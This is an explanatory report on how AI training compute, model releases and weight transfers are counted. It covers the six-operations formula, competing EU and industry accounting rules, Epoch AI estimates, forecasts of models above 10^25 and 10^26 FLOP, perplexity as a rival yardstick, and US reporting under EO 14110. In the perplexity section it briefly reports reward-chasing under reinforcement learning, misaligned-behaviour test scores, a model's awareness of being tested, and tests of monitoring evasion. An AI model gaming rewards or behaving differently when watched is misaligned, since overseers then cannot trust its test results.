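# Public Statistics on AI Training Compute and Model-Weight Transfers

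## What would be counted, and who would see it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and the largest training runs take more than 10^25 of them. Lawmakers use this measure because a developer can estimate it before a model exists, and because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. In the European Union and elsewhere, legal duties now begin at a compute threshold, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Governments and outside researchers also want to know which large models companies release and where the model weights go. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

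Public statistics on AI training compute and model-weight transfers would resemble the tables statistical offices publish on energy or trade, with totals and averages covering many companies. No government appears to publish a full series. Some authorities collect figures in confidence, a few companies publish figures for single models, and researchers estimate much of the rest. The meaning of a published total would depend on what was counted, and the definitions are not fully settled.

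### Calculating training compute

A FLOP total is a count of operations, while the similar abbreviation FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, it would perform 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week.

There are two usual ways to get the count for a whole model. One starts from the model itself. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through its parameters, another name for the weights. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, set out the arithmetic. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, costs about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which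 works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much again. That makes six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula includes only those active parameters.

The other way starts from the machines:

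training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and Erben and colleagues put the usual range at 20% to 60%. Training a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips at 40% utilisation, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second (roughly that of NVIDIA's H100), would take about 6×10^25 FLOP. This is a different and larger model than the one above. The total would be about 3×10^25 at 20% utilisation and 9×10^25 at 60%, so an outsider who knows the chips and the dates but has to guess the utilisation can misjudge the total substantially.

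When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both and take the geometric mean. For Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta (anyone may download its weights), the simple formula gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, and a detailed count that allows for long texts gives 4.06×10^25. The law sets its thresholds at powers of ten, so errors of this size seldom matter much. The bigger disagreements are about which work to include in the total.

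### Why two honest totals differ

After pretraining a model on a large amount of text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and training adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. Writing an answer takes two operations per parameter for each token and training on it takes six, so *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses a coefficient of eight. A company that counts only the training pass would report three quarters of the total. The same method would miss far more of the computation for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only 10^11 to train on it, so leaving out the search would omit more than 99% of the total.

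Synthetic data, text that a model writes for use in training, raises the same difficulty. *RODS* (2026) describes a small project in which training took 448 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour) and generating the data took another 448, though with fewer operations per hour. *It's All Training* (2026) reports 16,044 GPU-hours, of which 6,145 went to the final synthetic corpus and the rest to exploratory work. That total omits calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that helped produce the training data, and nobody outside Google could have counted the operations in those calls exactly.

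Proposed rules differ on which compute to count. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, told companies in its 2024 *Issue Brief* to leave out discarded versions of a model and recomputation done only to save memory, and to accept approximations that change the total by less than 5%. Heim and Koessler went further and would have counted only pretraining, because fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, then usually added about 1%, and developers repeat it so often that measuring it each time seemed impractical. That argument is now weaker, as Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that used about 20% of its compute after pretraining.

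Erben and colleagues count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but not for failed runs or for synthetic data that another model could reuse. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do count compute used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps 10 counts the compute for all 100. The *Guidelines* exclude failed experiments on the ground that they improve the model only through what people learn from them.

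*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would count the whole project, including failed work, to make the accounting harder to game. DeepSeek reported direct costs of under $6 million for its V3 model, but that sum did not cover training R1, the stronger model from which V3 had learned. The Commission's guidelines would also let a developer leave out the training of such a teacher model. The paper allows two exemptions. A developer need not count open models and datasets that it got free from others, although a regulator might still count anything the developer itself released in the previous six months, so that companies can't avoid counting a half-finished model by publishing it. A developer also need not count work done only to reduce risks to society, provided it can justify the claim to an auditor. The paper would let developers estimate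 what they cannot measure, and it recommends separate thresholds for money and compute, both updated regularly.

An invented project shows what is at stake. A developer pretrains the 100-billion-parameter model above, then runs reinforcement learning on 1 trillion tokens. Beforehand, a model of the same size wrote 10 trillion tokens of private synthetic data, most of which the developer threw away. One earlier pretraining run failed a third of the way through. In units of 10^24 FLOP:

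| Rule | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Synthetic data | Failed run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler | 9.0 | – | – | – | 9.0 |
| Erben and colleagues | 9.0 | 0.8 | – | – | 9.8 |
| European Commission | 9.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | – | 11.8 |
| Casper and colleagues | 9.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 14.8 |

Two of the four totals fall below 10^25 FLOP and two fall above it, though nobody has lied. The Commission also accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure. That margin around 11.8 × 10^24 FLOP runs from 8.3 × 10^24 to 15.3 × 10^24, which includes all four totals.

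Adding up the figures for model variants can also count the same compute more than once. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model of 9×10^24 FLOP into five products, each with 1% more compute. Each product's total is correctly given as about 9.1×10^24 FLOP, but the five totals sum to about 4.5×10^25, nearly five times the compute actually used. The Frontier Model Forum's solution was to report only the best variant of each base model in a six-month period. That keeps the list short, but a statistician would get a more accurate total by counting the shared base once and adding the extra compute for each variant.

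The accounting problem already arises in company disclosures. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to ITHome's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. The figure included reinforcement learning, but readers learned this only from a later clarification on Twitter, which backslashN (2026) relayed in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The disclosure also did not name the models that were exceptions.

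The right rule probably depends on how the count will be used. A narrow count that excludes failed runs is defensible for estimating what one model can do, since engineers learn from those runs much as they learn from reading papers. If the aim is to measure how much computing developers devote to building models, the count should include failed runs. Casper and colleagues also ask for itemised, auditable reports. This may be their most useful principle for statistics, because a regulator that holds the separate figures can publish either total and state which one it is.

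### Releases, transfers and access

In EU law, the nearest thing to a release is "placing on the market". According to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, a provider can do this through an API (a connection that lets customers' software send requests to the model), a public repository, a cloud service, or a product with the model inside. For the statistics, a large model release can mean the first time a developer makes a model above a stated compute level available outside the company by any of these routes. A model that the company trains and keeps for its own staff would not be counted, however large it is.

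A weight transfer occurs when a copy of a model's weights passes to another holder or another country. This includes a developer installing its model in its own data centre abroad, a developer licensing a copy to run on a customer's servers, and theft. The European Commission treats serious breaches in which weights leave the provider's control as incidents that providers of the most advanced models must report.

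Remote access differs from a transfer because the weights don't move. A user in Nairobi who puts questions to a model running in Virginia receives text, and the developer can monitor that use, refuse requests and close the account. After a transfer, the new holder can run the model offline, retrain it or copy it, and the developer has no reliable way to recall it. A closed-weight model, whose developer keeps the weights, may therefore have millions of foreign users and no foreign transfers. An open-weight model is released once, and each download by a new holder is then a transfer. Casper and colleagues mention a rule the US government drew up in 2025 to control exports of weights from models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That rule concerned transfers, and the government would have learned very little about them from user numbers.

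### Who sees the figures

A developer can send its figures in confidence to a regulator, publish them for each model, or contribute them to a published total, and these options serve quite different purposes.

The regulator can ask for a great deal in a confidential report. Erben and colleagues propose that it receive both compute estimates, along with the number of chips, the training time and the utilisation, and investigate when the two estimates disagree. Heim and Koessler point out that cloud companies could confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design. None of this is public, however. An outsider can check that the law requires a report, but has to take on trust that the report was accurate and that someone in the regulator's office read it.

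When companies disclose figures for each model, anyone can check the arithmetic. Meta says it used 16,384 H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need about ten weeks to perform 4×10^25 operations. Large training runs usually last two to four months, so the figures are consistent. However, this check covers only the models and runs that a company chooses to describe.

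A published total might give the number of models that crossed 10^25 FLOP in a year, or the sum of their training compute. Outsiders could use it to test claims about the industry as a whole and to assess whether the regulator has set its threshold sensibly, but not to catch one company in a false statement. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would have passed 10^25 FLOP at dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. An official count would have replaced that range with a single number. The count would be only as accurate as the confidential reports behind it, which is a reason to want both the reports and the published total. When few developers report, a total can also reveal one company's figure, and statistical offices have rules to prevent that.

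Companies have real reasons to resist. Training compute is a large part of what a model costs, so rivals can infer a company's spending and ambitions from it, as Belfield (2025) acknowledges in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*. Anyone who knows that a model took 9×10^24 FLOP and has 100 billion parameters can also use the formula to work out that it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and developers guard the size of their datasets closely. But companies do set these interests aside when they think the reason is good enough. McCandlish said that disclosure would hurt Anthropic competitively but that the subject was important enough to justify it. OpenAI made the same judgment in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026 about a different secret, how well its models predict text. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring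 model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and remarked that labs rarely share such data.

Some figures are riskier to publish than others. Belfield worries that naming the computing cluster for a coming training run could invite a cyberattack, though he adds that clusters are becoming too big to hide from satellites. He proposes assuring the public that security is adequate while giving the details of protective measures only to governments. A table of weight transfers by city might help a thief by showing where the copies are, while a total of FLOP across ten companies would not.

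Competition law is relevant because companies that learn each other's costs and plans can coordinate without ever agreeing to. Belfield thinks the danger lies in private exchange among a few competitors, and that giving the same information to the public or to a government should raise no antitrust concern. That conclusion seems a little hasty for plans, since his list of things to share begins with the expected start and end dates of training, and he grants that rivals might change their own schedules in response. Totals for a past year would give rivals much less to act on.

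## Outside estimates of training compute, and what they say about capability

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, publishes the closest thing to a public series on training compute. Its free database covers more than 3,200 machine-learning systems from 1950 to the present, and lists training compute, parameters, dataset size, cost and hardware where the institute can find or estimate them. Epoch estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval from fourfold to sixfold. The difference compounds, so over three years compute would grow 64-fold at the low end of that interval and 216-fold at the high end.

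The largest training run in the database is Grok 4's, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Elon Musk's company xAI released the model in July 2025. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached 2.5×10^27 FLOP by July 2026. Either the largest runs have stopped growing that fast or outsiders can no longer see them, and the database alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Estimating what a developer does not disclose

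When a developer publishes a model's parameter count and number of training tokens, an estimator can calculate its training compute directly with the six-operations formula. Otherwise, the estimator needs other evidence.

Some outside estimates of training compute are based on the hardware used. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At the A100's peak speed, 95 days on that many chips would give 6.4×10^25 FLOP. At the usual utilisation of 20% to 60%, the real figure is between 1.3×10^25 and 3.8×10^25 FLOP.

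Training cost can also give a rough estimate of compute. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied rumours that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost billions and said that training it had cost "a few $10M's", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. If training cost $30 million, an hour on an H100 cost $2, and the chips ran at 40% of peak, the money would have bought 15 million chip-hours, or about 2×10^25 FLOP.

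The most indirect method starts from the price customers pay. A model with more active parameters costs more to run, so its price and the developer's likely profit margin give a rough idea of its size. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about compute on the forum LessWrong, used this method to guess that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, which comes to 7.8×10^13 tokens and 3×10^26 FLOP. After McCandlish of Anthropic said, in one vague sentence, that most of the year's Claude models were below 10^26 FLOP, Nesov replied to backslashN with a revised guess of 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter. That gives about 7×10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the earlier figure. The estimate is sensitive to the parameter count because it enters twice, once directly and once through the number of tokens.

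A company's total chips are easier to estimate, since Epoch AI can use satellite images and permits for its data centres, but the total only gives an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model. The largest data centre Epoch knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. Running at 40% of peak for 90 days, it could perform 2×10^27 FLOP, which is at least twenty times the training compute of most Claude models released this year.

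Many models have no compute estimate. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that the database held 70 notable base models from 2023, of which only 44 had a compute figure. A model counts as notable if it meets any of several criteria, such as a thousand citations, a training cost above $1 million, a million monthly users or a record score. Smaller models often meet none of them. Of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, only 156 were notable. Models that a company never announces don't appear in any version of the list, and announced ones can be added months late.

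Developers have also become less open. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose, gave an average score of 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Training compute was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Part of the fall may reflect changes to the index, which had new indicators in 2025 and included companies such as xAI and Alibaba for the first time. Still, compute estimates that rely on public information become less reliable when developers publish less, and estimates for frontier models, which attract the most interest, are affected first.

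### How many models pass a threshold

Two forecasts from spring 2025 tried to work out how many models a compute threshold would catch. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and 2 above 10^26, as of April 2025. By the end of 2028 they expected 165 models above 10^25, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. Epoch AI published its own projections a month later. For the higher threshold, the two compare as follows:

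| Forecast of models above 10^26 FLOP | Date | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | start of 2027 | about 30 | about 10 to 80 |
| Kumar and Manning | end of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

Kumar and Manning's range is a 90% interval, while Epoch AI's low and high figures come from separate scenarios, one in which investment stalls and one in which it booms. If Epoch AI's middle estimate grows at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030, it reaches about 120 at the start of 2029. That is about 50% more than Kumar and Manning's 81, but well inside their interval.

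Both forecasts rest on the same database, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems. Epoch AI starts by projecting the largest training run of each year from investment, chip prices and training time, then distributes other models below it in the pattern of past years. Kumar and Manning start from all the computing that AI will use. They estimate that it will grow 4.1 times a year, a weighted average of 3.4 and 6.3 that gives the lower rate three times the weight. They assume that 40% of this computing goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The largest model takes between 5% and 50% of that share, and the rest goes to smaller models in roughly the historical proportions.

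No public count exists for late 2026, so nobody can yet score either forecast properly. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that the count above 10^26 FLOP will fall short of the forecasts, since new Claude models were obvious candidates to cross that threshold. The 40% assumption is a second reason for doubt. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. At the same $2 an hour and 40% of peak, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Anthropic could have made several such runs without approaching 40% of its spending. The calculation is crude, and other companies may divide their computing differently, but it suggests that a company's spending can rise sharply while its individual training runs stay modest.

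Kumar and Manning also counted models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, and expected the number to stay fairly stable at 14 to 16 a year through 2028. A regulator might prefer this relative threshold to a fixed one, which captures more models every year. But the regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, which is now the figure outsiders are least sure of.

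### What a national share leaves out

Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the estimated training compute of the models Epoch AI lists as notable for each year and divides the total among the United States, China and the rest of the world. If a model has organisations in several countries, its compute is split equally among them. The United States and China account for nearly all of the total.

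The estimates do show that very few countries produce models anywhere near the frontier, and errors are unlikely to overturn that. The split between the United States and China is much less certain, because models without a compute estimate are left out of the sum. Suppose American companies train five models of 10^26 FLOP in a year and Chinese companies train five of 10^25. The true American share is 91%. If three of the American models are disclosed too poorly to estimate, the chart shows 80%, and China's share appears to rise from 9% to 20% even though only American disclosure has changed. Chinese developers release many models with open weights, so their parameter counts are public and their compute is comparatively easy to estimate.

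A few models also dominate the total. In Kumar and Manning's figures for 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra accounts for 5×10^25 of the 1.35×10^26 FLOP used to train all notable models. If its true figure were twice the estimate, the year's total would be too low by more than a quarter.

The share also does not show where the chips were located or who could use the finished model. The database credits compute to the organisation's country, so an American company's training run in a data centre abroad still counts as American. Poleg warns that the chart describes the selected models and does not measure a country's AI investment or capability.

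### Compute as a guide to capability

The case for counting compute rests on its link to what models can do, which used to be fairly good. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* found that average scores on two large collections of test questions rose smoothly with scale, and that compute predicted them moderately well. Scores on individual tasks were harder to predict.

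Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and at that pace GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining. Transformer reported, based on Epoch AI's estimates, that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, a model many people had found disappointing. Still, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The acceleration began around the time that reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning.

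McCandlish disclosed that the Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP include some that advanced the frontier, and that a number of them used considerably less. ITHome reports that he credited much of the recent gain to better algorithms and expected AI to speed up algorithms research even if training runs hardly grow. Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with the strongest models, in the Mythos and Fable lines, having used more than 10^26 FLOP.

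A small example shows how much a compute series can miss. *Algorithmic efficiency* is the amount of capability a developer gets from each operation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gathers three estimates of its growth, which come to about 2.8, 3 and 4 times a year. Take a company that trains one model every year with 9×10^25 FLOP while its efficiency triples annually:

| Year | Compute used (FLOP) | Year-0 compute for an equally good model | Compute now needed to match the year-0 model |
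|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9×10^25 | 9×10^25 | 9×10^25 |
| 1 | 9×10^25 | 2.7×10^26 | 3×10^25 |
| 2 | 9×10^25 | 8.1×10^26 | 1×10^25 |
| 3 | 9×10^25 | 2.4×10^27 | 3.3×10^24 |

A published table would contain only the second column. Its readers would see the company's training compute stay just below 10^26 FLOP, even though its year-3 model matched one that would have taken 27 times the compute in year 0. The last column matters for the spread of capability because by year 3 a much smaller developer that knows the same methods can reproduce the original model with less than 10^25 FLOP, and so fall below the European threshold as well.

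The example is deliberately extreme. If compute grows fivefold a year while efficiency triples, their product grows fifteenfold, and a compute series would capture about 60% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The calculation also assumes that an efficiency improvement helps equally at every scale, which is probably not quite true.

Nesov makes a similar calculation with guessed figures for real models. If Claude Fable 5 took 3×10^26 FLOP to train, and methods that became available later in 2026 make training three times as efficient, a developer with those methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. He offers this as a partial answer to backslashN, who feared that the disclosure had undermined international agreements based on monitoring compute. The answer is fair for this year, but on the same assumptions, another tripling of efficiency would lower the requirement to about 3×10^25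 FLOP.

Anthropic responded by asking for a lower threshold. It had supported 10^26 FLOP as a starting point in California's law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish said the higher threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules. He thought the change would affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains more efficiently, although he can't see their figures. At a tripling a year, lowering a threshold tenfold offsets about two years of progress. After that, legislators would have to lower it again or add a test of capability.

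### Compute for research

Compute can still be important to AI progress. Developers may have shifted it from the final training run to the experiments that come before, which statistics on single runs would not include.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at the question. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated for eleven weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of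 the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to say that material had been redacted and to state its main conclusions.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's 80%. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more of it. He uses Ryan Greenblatt's model, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI quadruples effective labour and research compute stays fixed, progress speeds up by a factor of 2.1. If research compute quadruples too, the factor is 4. The exponents are assumptions, but the basic objection seems right. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out a large role for research compute, and Anthropic's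 spending grew enormously over the period.

Anthropic's share-listing documents might have been expected to help, since a company that sells shares has to describe its costs and risks. What journalists have drawn from them concerns money and use more than FLOP. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the value of the company's own use of Claude, at customer prices, first exceeded its monthly staff costs (leaving out stock-based pay) in April 2026. That value rose more than 250-fold between January and September. The filing also describes the compute devoted to internal use as speeding up development. These figures show that AI now does a great deal of work inside Anthropic, but they don't separate a training experiment from an accountant's spreadsheet. (How companies divide their computing is a subject of its own.)

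The listing documents of 26 October also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of a new model by more than a month. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. That is correct, and an annual compute total wouldn't let outsiders confirm the delay, since a run moved from November to January would appear in the next year's figure. A regulator with a confidential record of planned and actual start dates could check the claim.

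### Perplexity, a rival measure

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different yardstick and published its own figures for it. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its *loss* is the average, over a test text, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token)

where N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is e raised to that loss, so OpenAI also calls the loss *log-perplexity*, and a lower figure means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test text, which is the company's own computer code. Its perplexity was therefore 2.7, as if it were choosing at each step among 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the current flagship, 0.761, for a perplexity of 2.1.

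Loss is a useful measure because it shows what pretraining achieved, regardless of the resources used. In the example of the company with flat compute, the loss would fall every year. Loss also remains informative for longer than an ordinary benchmark, on which good models eventually all score close to 100%. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that important abilities appeared at levels of loss that nobody could have predicted, and that groundbreaking mathematics began at about 0.76. He expects further surprises between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits until they can better understand and monitor their models.

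Comparing companies is difficult, as Pachocki concedes. Models cut text into tokens in different ways, and a longer token is usually harder to predict. If one model divides a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens with a loss of 0.8 per token, and another divides it into 200 tokens with a loss of 1.0, both have a total loss of 200. They predict the passage equally well, even though the first model's loss per token is a fifth lower. Dividing the total by bytes instead of tokens solves this problem, but the companies would still need to use the same text.

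Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison with OpenAI's models is possible. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays Microsoft's announcement that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the text, and its model divides text into tokens in the same way. Anthropic's figures range from 0.313 for the first Claude in 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. Because they share neither OpenAI's test text nor its tokenization, they do not show that Claude predicts text three times as well as GPT-6.2 Astra.

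thezvi had expected Anthropic to wait until 14 December before publishing such numbers, because of the restrictions on a company that has just sold shares. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released them ten days earlier. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, and a better guide to capability than total training compute. He even thinks that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. But he argues against using loss alone as a limit, and his best evidence comes from setting it beside Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release. Losses are comparable only within one company.

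| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | Anthropic | 0.238 | 175.8 |
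| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different scores, because OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason, and pretraining loss does not reflect that training. A limit on how low loss could go would have blocked GPT-4.5 before o3, which is more capable. The mismatch is smaller for Anthropic's August model, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score. Over longer periods the two measures move together, and the model with the lowest loss in the table has the highest score. The capability scores are also biased, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.

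The relationship between loss and capability also seems to change over time. thezvi notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. 机器之心 cites an analysis by METR in which OpenAI's loss has fallen 4 to 10 times as fast since the beginning of 2026, without a comparable acceleration in the capability index. Someone looking only at loss would have seen stagnation in the first period and perhaps overestimated progress in the second.

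Kaplan also objects that if loss became a limit, companies could make it look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. They could, for example, change how training ends or leave the test text in an unfamiliar format. To look worse on a capability index, they would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. Companies might also respond to a loss limit by building smaller base models and training them harder with reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence that this could be less safe, he reports that the score for misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's automated tests was higher for the small Haiku 5.5 (3.19) than for Fable 5.2 (2.67). He calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the model most aware that it was being tested.

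Compute can be gamed too, since a developer can plan a run to finish just below 10^26 FLOP. Developers have much less reason to game a statistic that triggers no duty, which is an argument for publishing some figures that no law uses as a threshold. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies. These evaluators could also run every company's base model on the same text, which they would have to keep secret because a model that had seen it in training could score well from memory.

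## United States federal reporting: collected in confidence, never published as totals

For about fifteen months, American companies had to report many of the figures that outsiders must now estimate. Under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, a company had to tell the Commerce Department if it was training, or intended to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and who held the model's weights. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the government does not appear to have published any total from the reports it received.

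### The survey of January 2024

The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are very good, or could easily become so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Nobody can be sure of a model's abilities before it exists, so in practice the compute threshold determined who had to report. Models trained mainly on biological sequences had a threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower.

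A company above the threshold had to describe its current and planned training, name the owners and holders of the weights, and explain how it protected the training and the weights. It also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for a system's flaws. A cluster's owner had to report the cluster's location and total computing power.

The best public record of what officials collected is *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a proposed rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that surveys defence suppliers. In it, the Bureau disclosed that it had sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning advanced AI models, and that it had collected information under the order. It did not disclose how many companies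 answered, how many training runs they reported or how much computing power they had. Because the survey went to model developers, a cloud company that owned a huge cluster but trained no large models may not have received it.

The Bureau published one number, an estimate that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, to show that the rule would not burden small businesses. Readers learn very little from a range that starts at zero, especially one published more than seven months after a mandatory survey. The Bureau added that the threshold was higher than the compute of "all or virtually all models in use", citing Epoch AI's public research instead of its own confidential survey data. It may have done this to protect the few companies that answered.

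### The quarterly rule that never took effect

The rule proposed in September 2024 would have replaced the single survey with a routine. A company would have had to email the Bureau every quarter if it had carried out either of two activities or planned to within six months:

- a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring, developing or coming to possess a cluster with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second

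A cluster at that second threshold would contain about 100,000 H100 chips. Running at 40% of its peak, it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days.

The Bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to reply to a request for clarification. Once it had nothing more to report, it would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. The Bureau expected all of this to take new respondents about 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if there were 15, which is a small burden for companies able to afford such clusters.

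The definitions were better than those in many later proposals. A multiplication followed by an addition counted as two operations, as in the six-operations formula, and training included reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. However, the Bureau did not make clear whether developers should add up the compute from each stage. If pretraining took 9×10^25 FLOP and reinforcement learning took 2×10^25, the model would have crossed the threshold only if the developer added the two.

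The questions had to cover the same subjects as the order: training activities; the ownership, possession and protection of weights; red-teaming results; and other matters of safety or national security. The Bureau did not have to ask for an exact FLOP figure for each run. It could have done so, but it could also have operated the scheme knowing only that certain runs were above 10^26.

### Totals the reports could have supported

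Officials had wanted a statistic from the start. The Bureau explained that the government needed to know how many American companies were developing these models, planned to develop them or had the necessary hardware. The reports could have supported that count and several others, though each would have needed some care:

| Possible total | Source | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with something to report | Quarterly notifications | Some plans never go ahead |
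| Training runs above 10^26 | Notifications and answers | One run can appear in several quarters |
| Combined cluster capacity | Cluster reports under the order | Two companies may report one cluster |
| Holders of model weights | Answers on ownership and possession | One model may have several holders |
| Total training compute | Extra questions from the Bureau | The rule did not require exact figures |

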